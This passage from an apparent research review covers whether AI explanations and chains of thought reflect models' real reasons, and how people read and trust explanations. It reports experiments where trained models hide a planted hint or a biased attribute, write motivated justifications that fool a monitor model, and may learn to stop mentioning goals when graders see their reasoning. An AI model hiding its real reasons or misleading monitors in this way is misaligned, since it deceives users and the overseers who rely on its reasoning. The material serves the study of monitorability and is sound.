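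In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the model prompts with hints that pointed to a wrong option and rewarded it for choosing that option. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts. In most of the test scenarios, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote an argument that the wrong option was right.

In this experiment, the reward depended on the final answer, and no rater penalized the model for admitting that it used the hint. Reinforcement learning makes a whole response more likely when its final answer earns a reward, so it reinforced a false argument for the hinted option as much as an honest "I chose C because of the hint". If the model already wrote arguments far more often than admissions, the reward did not favor a change. The model had already been through a lot of training, so the experiment can't show whether any such habit came from imitating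 people or from earlier preference training.

*Do models say what they learn?* describes a similar experiment, which is close to the case of the refused applicant. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a chat model with 7 billion weights to decide loan applications, and they built simple biases into the task, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model came to decide entirely by the attribute they had chosen, such as nationality or gender, but its reasoning rarely named that attribute as a factor. The researchers call the work incomplete, and a bias that decides every case is cruder than a real lender's would be. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a new reason for its decisions without learning to state it.

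### Why the gains depend on the training problems

The early rise that Chen and colleagues saw has a nickname, the "free gift", because nobody rewarded it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when it occurs. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Another language model, the monitor, read the chains of thought and tried to tell which answers a hint had changed. The score was

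$$\text{share of changed answers caught}\times\text{share of unchanged answers cleared}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

The table shows the average gain in this score for different training problems. The early gain is the difference between the starting score and the highest score in the first 300 steps. The later gain is the change from that peak to step 800.

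| Training problems | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they are based on the highest of several noisy scores, which will usually be above the starting score even if nothing has improved. This effect may explain all of the small gain from science problems. Training the larger model on science problems slightly lowered its score on science questions. Problems that required following precise instructions helped most, and they still helped when the researchers added them at the end of training. Better performance on the tasks did not reliably make the reasoning more revealing.

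Hard problems were the least useful for training the smaller model, although Chen and colleagues had hoped they would have an effect. The model's average score was 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it usually solved, compared with 0.21 after training on problems it usually failed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that rarely succeeds gets too few rewards to settle into a consistent way of reasoning. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29.

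Both research groups also found that models revealed less when the test questions were harder. This is compatible with METR's finding that models show their working on difficult clues, because METR made the clue difficult, whereas here the question was difficult and the hint could be easy. A hint helps most when a model can't solve the question itself, and the model needs to write least about the hint when the answer is easy to read off.

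It is also uncertain what had improved in the models that scored well. As the score rose, the models paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and attention from the answer back to the reasoning tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could do well on tests with planted hints by staying close to the prompt, while its reasoning remained a rationalisation. In a separate check, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and looked for a change in the answer. The results mostly agreed with the main score for the 4-billion-parameter model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

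### Justifying a choice that training has instilled

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model argues. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, it was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, it recommended one of two options to a user and was rewarded for always preferring one kind: the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the larger, delayed payoff. The prompt told it to reason before answering. After training, the researchers added a "constitution" to the prompt, a set of written principles in favour of the opposite behaviour. For instance, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs was now told to favour long-term benefit.

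As training went on, the models followed these principles less and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. In one case the model recommended taking the smaller payoff immediately and presented this as the helpful choice. It played down the principle about long-term value, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which means working towards a conclusion one already favours by stressing the points for it and playing down those against it.

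To measure it, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read each prompt, constitution and chain of thought. It gave a score from 1, for fully genuine reasoning, to 5, for fully motivated reasoning. One of the authors scored 50 examples from one setting on the same scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and at most one point apart in 46. After grouping scores of 1 and 2 as genuine and the rest as motivated, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa,

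$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two judges would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.80. That was also the value Howe and Carroll got.

This is good agreement, but it comes from one person who knew what the study was designed to detect. It also shows only that the judge and the author read the texts the same way. The study didn't examine the model's internal states, so it can't show whether the model's conclusion was really fixed beforehand.

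The prompt is a bigger concern. In the four settings with two options, the main version asked the model to say which response it believed was correct before it went through the principles, so any reasoning after that was bound to look like a defence of an answer already given. Howe and Carroll reply that the model had the principles in its prompt when it stated its first view. They also tried a prompt that only told the model to follow the principles. The models then complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over training, although less smoothly than with the main prompt. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so some of the unevenness may be chance.

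Motivated reasoning can mislead readers even when the chain of thought records it accurately. The model may have weighed the points it lists and based its recommendation on them, but training had biased which points it raised and how much weight it gave them, and this doesn't appear in the text. A reader would conclude that the principles supported the immediate payoff, and might expect different principles to produce a different recommendation. In these experiments, however, the recommendation increasingly followed the training. Howe and Carroll therefore treat motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness as separate problems.

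The justifications could mislead another model. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor and counted the cases where it spotted a violation from the final answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Such cases became more common over training in every setting. Gemini was misled much less often as a monitor, with at most 2 such cases out of about 60.

### When training acts on the reasoning text

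All these training experiments used artificial tasks, and most used small models. Howe and Carroll's model and the target model in Li, Guo and colleagues' study each had 8 billion weights, and Xiong and colleagues' models had 4 billion or fewer. Chen and colleagues trained a version of a commercial model, but on hints they had planted. Evidence from ordinary training of commercial models is scarcer, and some of it exists because of a mistake.

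Developers could also reward or punish the reasoning text itself. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising the content of a chain of thought can stop a model from mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid such grading, but it later discovered that automatic graders had been able to read the chains of thought during some of the training of its released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no sign of a substantial effect. The graders' scores were much the same with and without access to the reasoning, and a standard measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant.

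*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that the evidence rules out a large effect better than a rare one. Graders that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of these and got a lower score each time, that would be only 15 attempts in every million (the review gives 150, an arithmetic error), too few to show up in OpenAI's checks. But the training run was so large that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal. The review estimates the probability of this kind of suppression at about 3%.

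The review also argues that other parts of training may matter more. OpenAI sometimes trains models on text from earlier ones, so a new model can imitate an old model's habit of leaving things out of its reasons. Rewards for final answers can also affect the style of the reasoning.

A broader OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) by Wang, Low and colleagues, had similar results. It found that models that predict text better after pretraining can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. Neither ability proves that a model hides anything, and the researchers call them imperfect indicators. They still expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

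Training might also be able to reverse such losses. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's output. The reward needs no monitor, so the model can't earn it by learning to fool one. The extra stage improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor. But a chain of thought that argued from the applicant's low income to a refusal would also make the refusal easy to predict, even if her postcode had decided it.

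## Experiments on how people read explanations

Even an accurate explanation can mislead, as when the bank's loan officer mistook the postcode bar for another measure of income. Researchers test for such mistakes by showing people an explanation and asking what they think it means.

### Shared ideas about likely causes

Psychologists first studied the related problem of how people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment that they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

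Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible. The knit of a stocking seems a good reason to prefer it, but its place on a table doesn't. If this is right, people who only hear about a situation should give the same reasons as people who were in it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details. The table shows how the women's reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses and with the real effects.

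| Rating | Correlation with outsiders' guesses | Correlation with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Both the women and the outsiders were right about intelligence, where most people have a good idea of what counts as evidence. On the other three ratings, the women's reports resembled the outsiders' guesses much more than the real effects. These correlations are rough because each compares only five averages, and averages can hide individuals who reported their own reasons correctly. A later reanalysis found evidence that the women had some access to their reasons.

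*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. For example, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and the last one felt softest, without knowing that its position had made it feel that way. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

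People who read an AI explanation are like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. They have ideas about what should affect a loan decision or a diagnosis, and can use them to fill in what the explanation does not specify. Barez and colleagues draw an analogy between Nisbett and Wilson's findings and the explanations that language models write, but warn against treating the models as human. The findings about outsiders apply more directly to readers because readers are human.

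### Human purposes in highlighted text

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two things that people do with an explanation: learning which events led to the output, and attributing a purpose to those events. People attribute purpose even to moving shapes. In a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, viewers of a short animation described the shapes as having emotions and intentions. Similarly, someone who notices that translation software always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that the software believes all doctors are men.

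Jacovi and Goldberg apply this to systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words in a text and a predictor that makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlighting faithful because the predictor had no other input. But a reader still has to guess whether the highlighted words are a summary, made before any decision and containing everything that mattered, or evidence for a decision already made.

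In one example, a long review praises a book holder's strength and complains about its price. The selector highlights only the word "nice", and the predictor classifies the review as positive. A reader who takes the highlight for a summary will conclude that the holder's strength played no part. But the selector may have processed the whole review, classified it as positive and passed on a word that would lead the predictor to the same label. The reader can't tell from the highlight which happened.

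The positions of the highlights can also carry information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program to predict such systems' decisions from the positions alone. For one system that classified film reviews, this program was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system's own predictor may therefore have used the positions too, though the result doesn't prove it, and few readers would suspect it.

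As a remedy, Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the model decide from the full text first. A selector then picks some of the words, and the system checks that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. Readers can safely treat this kind of highlight as evidence, though it may not include everything that influenced the decision. They base their account of how people read highlights on earlier psychology research and didn't test it on people.

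### Misreading displayed importance scores

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read a simpler explanation. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with every word shaded in red. The shading was supposed to show how important each word had been to a model that classified the sentence's sentiment. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model, from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

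The scores behind the shading were random, so short and long words were equally likely to be dark. There is no single correct way to turn a shade of red into a number from 1 to 7, but two words with the same shade should get about the same rating. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model of roughly the form

$$\text{perceived importance}=f_0(\text{shade})+f_1(\text{word length})+f_2(\text{sentence length})+\dots,$$

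with adjustments for individual participants and sentences. Each $f$ is a curve estimated from the ratings. If people had paid attention only to the shade, every curve except $f_0$ would have been flat.

A word's shade had by far the largest effect on its rating, so people mostly read the display as intended. But other factors also affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and rose slowly during the session. They also depended on how dark a word's shade was compared with the others in its sentence. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words with the same shade.

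One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice" a pale surname. These comments fit Jacovi and Goldberg's view that readers compare a model with a human reader.

Word length and emotional content probably affect the ratings for different reasons. A longer word has a larger red area, which may make it look more important regardless of what the reader thinks of the word. The higher ratings for emotional words are better evidence of readers' priors, because people would use such words to judge a review.

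Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 new participants and real Integrated Gradients scores for English reviews. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran another version with sentences from Wikipedia and 100 people, 64 of whom saw random scores and 36 of whom saw SHAP scores. The table shows which effects were statistically significant with ordinary shading, excluding the SHAP group.

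| Effect on ratings | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the session | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no | not tested |

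Of these effects, only that of word length appeared every time, and it also appeared with SHAP scores. The effect of positive or negative meaning did not reappear in the one later experiment that tested it. The evidence that readers' opinions distort how they read the scores is therefore weaker than the evidence for visual distortion.

The Wikipedia experiment also tested whether the shading of one word affects how important the next word seems. In "headquartered in New York since", for example, people might judge "York" partly by the shading of "New". With random scores, a darker word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two belonged to the same phrase, at least when the second word had a medium shade. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, a darker neighbour made the word seem less important.

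With SHAP scores, neighbouring words again affected the ratings, but now a word's rating was influenced by the word to its right when both were in the same phrase. That influence could raise or lower the rating. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the reason is that the SHAP scores of nearby words are related. They present their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. It gives designers a reason to test their own displays, but no general rule for correcting them.

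In the experiment with Integrated Gradients, Schuff and colleagues compared the ordinary shading with two corrections. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each of the three displays. The first correction was a bar chart, which gives every word the same space and has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The second used the statistical model from the first experiment to lighten words that people were likely to overrate and darken words they were likely to underrate.

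The bar chart removed the effect of word length, but the adjusted shading replaced it with a different distortion that was just as strong. Schuff and colleagues say the adjusted shading removed the upward drift in ratings over the session, but this drift was not significant with ordinary shading in this experiment, so there was little to remove. Most of the other effects remained with both corrections, including that of a word's rank, which the researchers had expected the bar chart to fix.

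These experiments isolate how people read explanations because the scores were random, so neither a model's training nor a faulty explanation method can account for the errors. However, the same people misjudged long words when they saw shading but not when they saw bars, so the error depended on the display as well as the reader. Bove and colleagues describe such mismatches between components, and a designer can fix this one without teaching readers anything.

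The loan officer made a different kind of mistake. He correctly saw that the postcode bar was longer but misunderstood what it measured. Schuff and colleagues asked people how important a word was, not what its importance meant, so their results can't show how common his mistake is.

### Guessing which sentence influenced another

A chain of thought leaves more to interpretation than a score, because its sentences seem to follow from one another. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people often read such text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones.

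They used 15 easy maths problems and had two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, write a chain of thought for each. To find out whether an earlier sentence $s_c$ influenced a later one $s_t$, they deleted $s_c$, kept everything else before $s_t$, and had the model write the next sentence again. If $q$ is the problem and $M$ the sentence the model writes next, then $s_c$ influenced $s_t$ when

$$M(q,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})\not\approx M(q,s_1,\dots,s_{c-1},s_{c+1},\dots,s_{t-1}).$$

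The symbol $\not\approx$ means the two sentences differ in meaning. Levy and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, so any difference had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as an influence and 8 or more as no influence, and excluded cases in between.

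Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a chain of thought up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They earned more if they scored well.

In one question, James runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

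- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although option B looks right because it contains the number in the target sentence. When the researchers deleted C, the model's next sentence instead began "So first, maybe I should find".

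The participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, where guessing would give 25%, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct only about 40% of the time.

Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts but 20.9% on Qwen's, a large difference that the average doesn't show. Random guessing would give about 25% on both. The below-chance score on Qwen's texts suggests that they drew readers towards plausible but wrong options, such as option B. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and everyone answered the same ones, so a different set could give different results.

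### What the deletion test can detect

The test of readers is reliable only if the measure of influence is accurate. Like other deletion tests, this measure can miss a sentence's influence when the same content is available elsewhere. For example, the 60 metres in option B also appears in the problem, so the model may have taken the number from B in the original run and from the problem after the deletion.

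Temperature 0 makes the results repeatable, but a change in the model's probabilities shows up only if it changes the output. Suppose the model assigns a 51% probability to one next sentence and 49% to another. A deletion that reverses these figures changes the output and counts as an influence, although it barely affected the model. If a deletion instead lowers a sentence's probability from 95% to 55%, the output stays the same and no influence is counted.

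Some of the correct answers do look like effects of wording. In a problem about buying glasses, DeepSeek worked out a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer traced this doubt to an earlier calculation of the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model began to state its conclusion instead of questioning it. Perhaps the casual opening made a casual interruption more likely later. If so, it influenced the text, but few readers would call it the reason for the doubt.

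Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is too little evidence for claims about causes. They had the model continue many times from the same point, with and without a given sentence, and compared how often each outcome occurred. They also checked whether the model restated the deleted content later, as models often do. They found that sentences that set out a plan can strongly affect the model's final decision. A sentence like C could therefore matter, even though it announces a plan without containing one.

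The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them. METR found that chains of thought were most informative when a model couldn't reach the answer without written reasoning, and these problems may not have required much. Harder problems might produce reasoning in which each step depends more on earlier ones, and readers might then do better. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow the mathematics. They expect similar results elsewhere but haven't tested this.

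*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with harder problems and a different measure. Four of the researchers, two to each text, marked how the steps in 31 chains of thought relate to each other, for example which step follows from which. They agreed closely (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then applied the same scheme to many more texts.

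Lee and colleagues compared these links in QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems with a measure of causal influence. The measure prevents the model from using one step and records how much word probabilities in a later step change, so it also detects changes too small to alter the output. The measure predicted the links little better than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps. The apparent structure of a text can therefore differ from measured influence even on hard problems. But the links came from a language model that made some errors, and the annotators were describing the text rather than guessing what had caused each sentence.

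Levy and colleagues' result is good evidence that readers can't predict which deletions would change a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer. A reader who chose B in the sprint question could still correctly believe that the model multiplied 3, 3 and 60 to get 540 metres.

### Whether expertise helps

Levy and colleagues found that participants with a background in science or mathematics scored no better (28%) than those without one (30%). Education beyond a bachelor's degree, frequent use of AI and familiarity with reasoning text made no significant difference either. But the study didn't recruit people who research language models, who might know that deleting a seemingly unimportant phrase can change a model's output. Schuff and colleagues tested only laypeople, as did Jacovi and colleagues.

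Experts can misread explanations in their own subject, as the cancer researchers did with near-zero Shapley values. Long texts may be a separate problem for experts and laypeople alike. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even a faithful chain of thought can make it hard for a user to find an error.

It is also uncertain how many of the mistakes brief instruction would prevent, because neither Schuff and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues compared trained readers with untrained ones. Schuff and colleagues gave no training before their first experiment because they wanted to see how ratings changed with experience. Levy and colleagues explained the task but not how language models use their own text.

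## Experiments on when people believe explanations

A loan officer may understand a chart that explains an AI system's answer and still not believe the explanation. Researchers usually study belief by showing people an AI system's answers, some of which are wrong, and checking whether people accept more of the answers when they come with explanations.

A wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. Suppose a model calls a sarcastic film review positive because it contains the word "great", and the explanation software highlights that word. Someone who accepts the answer misjudges the review but understands why the model called it positive. Acceptance rates therefore measure how persuasive an explanation is, but not whether it misdescribed the model, which depends on where the explanation came from.

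### Reasons without content

An influential experiment on empty reasons involved no AI. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters ask 120 people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some people heard no reason. Others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

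| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small favours, an empty reason worked as well as a real one, but for big favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request out of habit and think about its content only when agreeing would take some effort.

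The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, and one of the two experimenters knew what result to expect. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), that the 33-point effect on small favours has a standard error of 14 points. For small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given the empty reason, a difference barely larger than its standard error of 11 points.

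In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated parts of the experiment. Two of the studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original result. In another, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. As Gelman points out, their claim is much weaker than the popular one that any reason will do.

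*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got fuller ones that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

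Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had empty explanations and all ten who had fuller ones. Two people without explanations felt that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with eight who had empty explanations and six who had fuller ones.

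Such small groups can only suggest an effect, and all the participants had a background in IT. The study also didn't compare faithful explanations with empty ones. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described calculations that never took place. The most relevant result is that eight people felt they understood after reading text that explained nothing.

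An explanation that looks wrong can make people trust a model too little. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Such explanations could still be faithful. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and readers may underestimate the network's accuracy.

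Plausible explanations don't always persuade people either. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) tested explanations that were plausible but had little to do with the AI's workings, in a task where participants had to tell winning from losing Eurovision songs. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any, and participants tended to keep to their own intuition. This is one of the few experiments to use deliberately unfaithful explanations. The result might not carry over to other tasks, because people may have firmer opinions about songs than about most questions they take to an AI. Research on misinformation found the opposite, judging by the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

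### Accepting wrong answers

Early studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%, so people would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

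In that situation, anything that makes people more trusting will improve their results. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and people accept its right answers at a rate $a_R$ and its wrong ones at a rate $a_W$. On yes-or-no questions, their accuracy is

$$p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W).$$

If an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes by $10(2p-1)$ points, where $p$ is the proportion of cases the AI gets right. Accuracy rises by 7.4 points when the AI is right 87% of the time and doesn't change when it is right half the time.

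Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Across their studies, 1,626 people judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. But explanations gave no significant improvement over displaying only the AI's confidence, because they often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

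The pilot study used the weights of a simple linear model to highlight words in beer reviews. These explanations described the model accurately, and only some of its answers were wrong. The main study also included explanations written by human experts, which could not describe the model's computation. The overall finding is about persuasion and doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

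*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. The AI was right 75% of the time and people were right 63% of the time. Explanations of individual predictions didn't significantly improve people's decisions.

The most informative experiment on language models is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 American adults answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people submitted Theta's answer as their own.

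| Response contains | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often in the first row because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without sources, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 and for right ones at 5.52.

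An explanation that increases reliance on wrong answers can still be the better choice for a very accurate model, at least if the user only wants correct answers. By the formula above, people in this experiment were right 44.5% of the time with only an answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 62.7% of the time with only an answer, 72.1% with an explanation and 69.2% with sources.

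Theta was fictional, and its explanations came from ChatGPT, which Kim and colleagues had told which answer to defend. They define an explanation as support for an answer rather than an account of how a model reached it. The experiment therefore can't show how often people form false beliefs about a model's reasons.

### Length and stated confidence

Explanations also persuade by their length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, given its explanations. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. To measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers computed

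$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_rN_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}I(c_i>c_j),$$

where $c_i$ is a person's estimate for one of $N_r$ right answers, $c_j$ the estimate for one of $N_w$ wrong answers, and $I$ is 1 if the first is higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information about doubtful answers that their explanations didn't pass on.

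In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones from 24 to 34. The shortest replies had about nine words and stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at telling which answers were right. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies.

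Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and this strongly affected people's estimates. The wording came from the researchers' instructions, not the model's own probabilities. A participant could therefore read "I am sure" about an answer to which the model gave a probability of 30%, which misrepresented the model's confidence. When the researchers counted only cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, people's estimates distinguished right from wrong answers better, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

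The models wrote the reasons in these explanations in response to a second prompt, after they had chosen an answer. Nobody tested whether these were the real reasons for the answers. The models are also several years old, though there is no obvious reason why readers would be less impressed by longer explanations from better models.

Kim and colleagues suggest that people without expertise rely on surface features such as fluency. They add that people tend to prefer detailed explanations, and that preference training pushes models to produce them. This would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models after such training. But Kim and colleagues only compared responses with and without an explanation, so they can't say how much of the explanations' effect came from fluency.

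### Showing people the reasoning text

Several newer experiments use the chain of thought itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems. Each group had 25 people. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

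| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning text increases acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct, but the table shows an increase only for right answers. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the differences for wrong answers could all be due to chance.

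DeepSeek V3, a different model, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they can't have been reports of how R1 reached its answers. Yet participants rated them helpful for understanding how the AI got there 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning text. R1's text may also have been unfaithful, but it came from the model that produced the answers. Participants judged 86.7% of the answers correct when they found R1's text helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

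In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought with planted errors. The more they agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it, the less likely they were to have detected an error. People who missed an error kept relying on the model. Participants were also poor at detecting missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in such steps without noticing. A reader who does this with a model's self-explanation may complete an argument that the model never used.

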